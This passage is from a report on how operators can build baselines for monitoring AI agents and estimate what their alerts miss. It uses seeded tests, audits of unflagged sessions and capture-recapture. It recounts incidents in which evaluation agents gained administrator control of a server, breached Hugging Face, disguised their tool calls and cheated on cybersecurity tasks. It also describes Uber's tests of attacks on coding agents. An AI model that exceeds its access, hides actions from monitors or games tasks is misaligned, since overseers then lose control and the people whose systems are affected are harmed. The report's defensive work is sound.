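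| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls | Responders began stopping the evaluation within six hours |

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, between the third and fourth signs. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Dubach summarises on a personal website, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day, still unaware that its own agents were involved. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, when it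 found Hugging Face credentials while investigating the 19 July alert.

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Missing a sign is a different problem from failing to act on one. The alert on 27 June was correct and would count towards a detector's recall, but OpenAI decided to let the run continue and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that network scanning looks like part of the job in a cybersecurity test, just as troubleshooting looked like an attack to Snowflake's detector.

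OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding agents, not research workloads. It has since extended the monitoring, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and gave no false positive rate, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

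Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. But the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

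METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately disguised, all in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR read. An operator should know which record its baseline comes from, because disguised tool calls can make a count wrong even if no sessions are missing.

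### Which baselines would have been contaminated

Neither developer says it used a learned baseline in these settings. OpenAI plans a "common monitoring baseline", but this means a minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, not a description of normal behaviour. The analysis below is therefore an inference from the dates.

The Medicare breach has a single known date, 18 June, so it would have contaminated only baselines whose logs included that day. In a rolling two-week log, the session would have dropped out on 2 July, 40 days before OpenAI discovered it. In a four-week log, it would have dropped out on 16 July, 26 days before. Removing known incidents from the log would not have helped in either case, because the session had already dropped out by the time the breach was discovered. A detector that permanently stores every site or action it records would have kept the session's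 entries.

The unauthorised activity on OpenAI's package server lasted much longer. Any two-week log of the research environment between 12 May and 19 July would probably have contained some of it. A two-week baseline begun after the server was rebuilt, when evaluations resumed on 7 July, would have included the whole attack on Hugging Face. It would have ended on 20 July, the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

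How contaminated a baseline is depends on what the operator counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board, which is at most about 6% of sessions. If their scores were extreme, they would still exceed a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, but a threshold set at the top 1% of scores would miss many of them. The package server's records were far more contaminated. METR looked at the part of the server's storage that held the message board and estimated that over 90% of the entries other than messages came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. This is a rough estimate from a sample chosen by a language model, but if the true share was anywhere near that, a baseline of the server's traffic would describe mostly bad behaviour, and using the median instead of the mean would not help.

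OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs for the main model progressed. A baseline that updated automatically during that run could have incorporated the increase as normal behaviour.

Anthropic's incidents made up a much smaller share of its logs, but a single run can still matter. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Suppose ordinary runs contact an average of 10 machines with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a threshold of 16. Adding that one run to a log of 141,006 raises the standard deviation to 24:

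threshold = 10.1 + 3 × 24.0 ≈ 82

Another run could then contact 80 machines without raising an alert. A threshold based on the median would stay at about 16. The figures for ordinary runs are invented.

Operators could wait before using logs for a baseline, so that any incidents in them have time to be discovered. The wait would have been nearly eight weeks in the Medicare case and at least six months in Anthropic's January case. But older logs match current work less closely. A metric that grows by 4% a week, as the length of Claude Code's longest turns did, rises by about a third in eight weeks. It may be more practical to use recent logs and keep the traces behind each baseline for at least several months. When an incident is discovered, the operator can then remove those sessions, recalculate the threshold, and check which later sessions should have raised an alert.

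## How operators can measure what their alerts miss

An operator who waits for incidents to come to light may not learn for months that a detector missed something. Reviewing alerts doesn't uncover these misses, as the Snowflake review showed, because alerts show only the bad sessions the detector caught.

A lack of alerts may also mean the detector isn't running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These were chats, not agent sessions, but an agent monitor can fail in the same way.

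To estimate the misses, an operator can stage bad sessions, read a sample of the sessions that raised no alert, or compare two detectors.

### Staging harmless bad sessions

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a bad session, run to see whether an alert follows. Suppose the shop wants to know whether it would notice someone tricking the support agent into revealing a customer's address. It adds some invented customers to the live database and opens an outside mailbox of its own. A tester then messages the agent and tries to get it to email an invented customer's address to that mailbox. Because the session uses the real model, tools, logs and alert queue, the test can expose a missing log field as well as a badly set threshold.

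The agent may refuse, leaving no bad session to detect. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. At 30%, the shop would need about 170 attempts to get 50 usable tests. It could instead script the tool calls under the agent's account, but then a detector that reads the agent's text would have no realistic text to check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so the invented customers need believable names and order histories.

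If 45 of 50 seeded sessions raise an alert, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of session the shop seeded, in the proportions it chose. Suppose it seeded ten sessions of each of five kinds, and the detector caught every session of four kinds but only half of the fifth, those with emailed addresses. If that fifth kind makes up 60% of real misconduct, recall is closer to 70%.

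Results from Uber show how much recall can vary between kinds of attack. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses language models to monitor coding agents on the company's laptops. They tested it on a benchmark of 260 benign and 42 malicious tasks, based partly on Uber's security data. It raised no false alarms and caught 28 of the 42 attacks, or 67%.

| Kind of attack | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
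|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 13 of 19 | 68% | 43% to 87% |
| Permission abuse | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| Manipulating reasoning or data | 5 of 9 | 56% | 21% to 86% |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |

The intervals, calculated here from the published counts, are so wide that even those for 20% and 100% overlap. An operator who cares about a particular kind of misconduct needs more than five tests of it. Even if the detector misses none, the operator needs 29 tests to be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%.

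Uber's detector has a quick first stage that passes suspicious sessions to a slower second one. Removing the first stage raised recall from 67% to about 80% but added two false alarms. The first stage was therefore discarding attacks that the second could have caught, although its designers had meant it to miss very few. The shop should record the step at which each missed test was dropped.

Testing one part of a monitoring system leaves the rest unmeasured. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that its red team, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested one key component of its training monitoring, not the full system.

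Uber also ran an exercise in which an attacker added a custom shell tool to an assistant and persuaded the agent to download and run a malicious script under the pretext of a sandbox test. The detector correctly raised an alert. The alert can therefore work in practice, but one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any recall.

Li and colleagues built a program that finds harder tests by varying known attacks and running them in isolation. It keeps the variants that get furthest, look most natural and could do the most damage. Such tests expose weaknesses well, but recall on them may be lower than on ordinary misconduct. Uber adds what it learns from them to the detector's reference material. An operator who does this has to leave some tests out of that material, because a detector's recall on attacks it has already learned is a poor guide to its recall on new ones.

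### Keeping the tests out of the next baseline

The shop should list the seeded sessions' identifiers in a separate file that the agent and the detector can't see, and that reviewers can open only after recording their decisions. A visible label could reveal the test, or the detector could learn the label instead of the behaviour. At Uber, 17% of the alerts sent for human review concerned real but non-malicious activity, mostly by the company's own security testers.

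Before calculating the next baseline, the shop removes every session on the list. Fifty tests that each read 100 records would make up 0.5% of a month's sessions, and leaving them in would raise the three-standard-deviation threshold from 16 records to 30. A detector that stores the network domains it has seen would also store the test mailbox's domain, so the shop should delete that entry or use a new domain for each test.

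Test results go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They point out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without a declared update. They propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The shop could run five tests a week, which gives 50 results in ten weeks. If recall is normally 90%, five misses in one week almost certainly mean that something has broken. Weekly tests like these would probably have revealed Anthropic's disabled filters within days.

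The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running regular penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at agents, and using evaluation results to validate existing controls. It doesn't suggest how many tests to run or how to estimate recall from them.

### Reading sessions that raised no alert

Seeded tests cover only misconduct that someone thought to imitate. A random sample of unflagged sessions can also include misconduct nobody anticipated, but the sample has to be large when bad sessions are rare.

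Suppose the shop's agent runs 100,000 sessions in ten months. Of these, 1,000 raise an alert and 20 of the alerts are correct. The team reads 600 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the unflagged sessions were bad, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%. The audit is therefore compatible with

0.005 × 99,000 = 495 missed sessions

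and recall could be as low as 20 / (20 + 495), or 4%. At 15 minutes per session, the team has spent 150 hours to learn this. To show that recall is at least 50%, it would have to read more than 13,000 sessions without finding a bad one, which would take about 3,300 hours.

With no misses in the sample, the estimated recall is 100%, which is misleading. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on measuring document searches, shows that finding no misses in a sample can bias the estimate strongly upwards. If the detector had missed 99 sessions, true recall would be 17%, but the audit would have a 55% chance of finding none of them. The shop should report the upper limit on misses as well as the estimate.

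One bad session in the sample represents 165 in the log (99,000 / 600), so finding one would reduce estimated recall from 100% to 11%. The result can therefore depend on one reviewer's judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. On seven tickets, the assistant called the activity malicious in its draft, but the analyst closed the case as benign. The assistant was clearly wrong on one. Either verdict was defensible on the other six, and five of those depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation against a signature of malicious activity. The shop should settle such questions in writing before an audit.

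Reviewers can also overlook bad sessions. The shop can measure how often this happens by adding known bad sessions to the ones they review. If reviewers recognise only 80% of these, the upper limit rises from 495 misses to about 620.

The sample also has to come from all the agent's activity, not just the part that reaches the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a pilot assessment by METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed all calls by sub-agents, so no sample of monitored sessions could have included that activity. The shop can look for similar gaps by comparing the customer database's access log with the agent's traces, since any read without a matching trace is activity that never reached the detector.

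Random audits work much better for common problems. In the sample that people labelled for OpenClawBench, about 8% of sessions contained careless actions. At that rate, 600 sessions drawn at random from the whole log would include nearly 50 sessions with careless actions, enough to estimate recall to within about 14 percentage points.

### Reading more where misses are likely

The shop can learn more while still reading only 600 sessions if it picks more of those that are likely to be bad. These include sessions that scored just below the threshold and sessions with high-impact actions, such as refunds or emails to outsiders. The shop reads 200 sessions from each of these two groups and 200 from the rest. To estimate the total, it counts each bad session as the size of its group divided by 200.

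| Group of unflagged sessions | Sessions | Read | Bad | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| High-impact actions, lower scores | 4,000 | 200 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All others | 93,000 | 200 | 0 | 465 | 0 |
| Total | 99,000 | 600 | 6 | | 80 |

Estimated recall is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. Without the weights, the estimate from six bad sessions in 600 would be 990 misses, about twelve times too many.

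If the 80 misses are divided this way, a simple random audit of 600 sessions has a 61% chance of finding none of them, compared with about 0.2% for the divided sample. The divided sample also reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 115 to 33.

The method doesn't require a good detector. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for measuring how many rule-breaking comments online platforms miss, and explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because people make the final decisions. This holds for the shop as long as it samples randomly within every group and uses the weights.

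However, if the shop finds nothing in 200 of the 93,000 other sessions, there could still be up to about 1,400 misses among them, compared with 495 in the whole log after the simple audit. The divided sample gives a better estimate if the shop has guessed correctly where the misses are, but a weaker guarantee if it hasn't. The session in which the agent read 12 records and emailed a stranger's address would be in the high-impact group because of the email, but a new kind of misconduct might be in neither of the smaller groups.

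Importance sampling gives each session its own chance of selection, which rises with how suspicious the session looks. Each bad session found then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses this technique to evaluate image classifiers on rare categories with few labels. However, a bad session that looked harmless can distort the estimate. If it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection and is selected, it adds 5,000 misses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore uses groups to protect against unreliable scores and applies importance sampling within each group. For a small team, the three groups above are easier to explain and check.

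### Comparing two detectors

An operator with two detectors can estimate the total number of bad sessions from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They tag and release the animals they catch, then count how many in a later catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large software projects.

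Suppose the shop's baseline catches 30 bad sessions and a language-model reviewer that reads every trace catches 20, and 10 of these sessions are the same. The baseline caught half of the reviewer's 20, so its recall is about 50%, and its own 30 are about half of the total:

30 × 20 / 10 = 60 bad sessions

Together the two detectors found 40 different sessions, so about 20 escaped both. With such small numbers, the standard error is about 10 sessions. The shop also has to record which detector raised each alert, because a queue that merges duplicates would otherwise lose the count of sessions that both detectors found.

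The estimate assumes that catching a session with one detector doesn't change the chance of catching it with the other. Detectors trained on the same log are likely to break this assumption because they miss the same kinds of sessions. Suppose there are 120 bad sessions, and 60 belong to the employee whose copying was already in the log. Both detectors learned his sessions as normal and flag none of them. They flag the same sessions as before among the other 60, so the estimate is still 60. The baseline's recall appears to be 50% when it is really 25%.

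The estimate can also be too low when some bad sessions are easier to catch than others. Suppose 20 of 100 bad sessions are obvious and 80 are subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each detector then catches 26 sessions on average, and about 17 of these are caught by both. The estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, when the true number is 100. The estimate is too high when the detectors specialise in different kinds of misconduct. If the shop's two detectors had only two sessions in common, the estimate would be 300.

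Anthropic's searches for unauthorised access can serve as an example, though the company didn't analyse them this way. By August it knew of four incidents, and its wider scan found the same four and no others as serious. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none. But a scan that catches half of such incidents would still have found all four about 6% of the time. Both searches also used AI to look for transcripts in which a model had reached the internet, so they could have missed the same incidents.

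The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. For capture-recapture, independent monitors need to use different evidence, not just different software. The shop could pair its baseline with the written rule about opening only the customer's own records. Two monitors that both read an agent's reasoning would be a poor pair, because a false claim in that reasoning that the agent's surroundings were simulated could mislead both.

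*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on counting disease cases, describes how to make the second search independent of the first by design, using a random sample of the whole population. For the shop, this means another random audit, which again works well only for common problems. Without such an audit, an operator should treat the result from two similar detectors as a probable minimum.

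### Checking a baseline before using it

Operators can check a baseline in similar ways before it produces any alerts. The shop can have people read a random sample of the sessions used to build it. If they read 300 and find none bad, contamination is probably below 1%. This rules out contamination reaching the 10% limit for a three-standard-deviation threshold, but not the 1% limit for a threshold set at the top 1% of scores. Also reading the highest-scoring sessions, as described earlier, removes much of the remaining risk.

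The reviewers should also note what kind of work each session involved, so the shop can compare the mix with the agent's current work.

Finding and removing problems doesn't show how many remain. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the training tasks for flaws, including ways to earn a reward by cheating. It found and fixed many problems but didn't measure how well the screening worked, and the model's later behaviour in training showed that the screening had missed some. The shop can measure its own screening by adding a few sessions with planted problems to the sample and counting how many the reviewers notice.

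The silent run on later weeks provides another check. With a two-week log of 4,700 sessions and a 1% target, the next 4,700 legitimate sessions should produce about 47 alerts, and anything from 28 to 66 is normal. If there are 150, the work has probably changed or the log was unrepresentative. A count of five is just as suspicious, because contamination or an unusual month may have pushed the threshold too high. The shop can also calculate a threshold from the later weeks and apply it to the original log. If that log came from the month of account merging, the later threshold would flag many sessions that the original one accepted.

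Finally, the shop can replay stored traces of past incidents through the new detector, after removing them from the log behind its baseline. Anthropic replayed the three incidents it disclosed in July through several of its defences. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. With only three incidents, the 95% intervals for recall are 29% to 100% and 9% to 99%, so replays are better for revealing a failure than for measuring recall. They also cover only discovered incidents, and developers may have built the newer detectors with those incidents in mind.

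The stored incidents are also useful for retesting the detector whenever it changes. Li and colleagues rerun Uber's detector on two benchmarks before they update its models or prompts. The shop could do the same with its past incidents and some of its seeded sessions, to check that a new threshold still catches what the old one caught.
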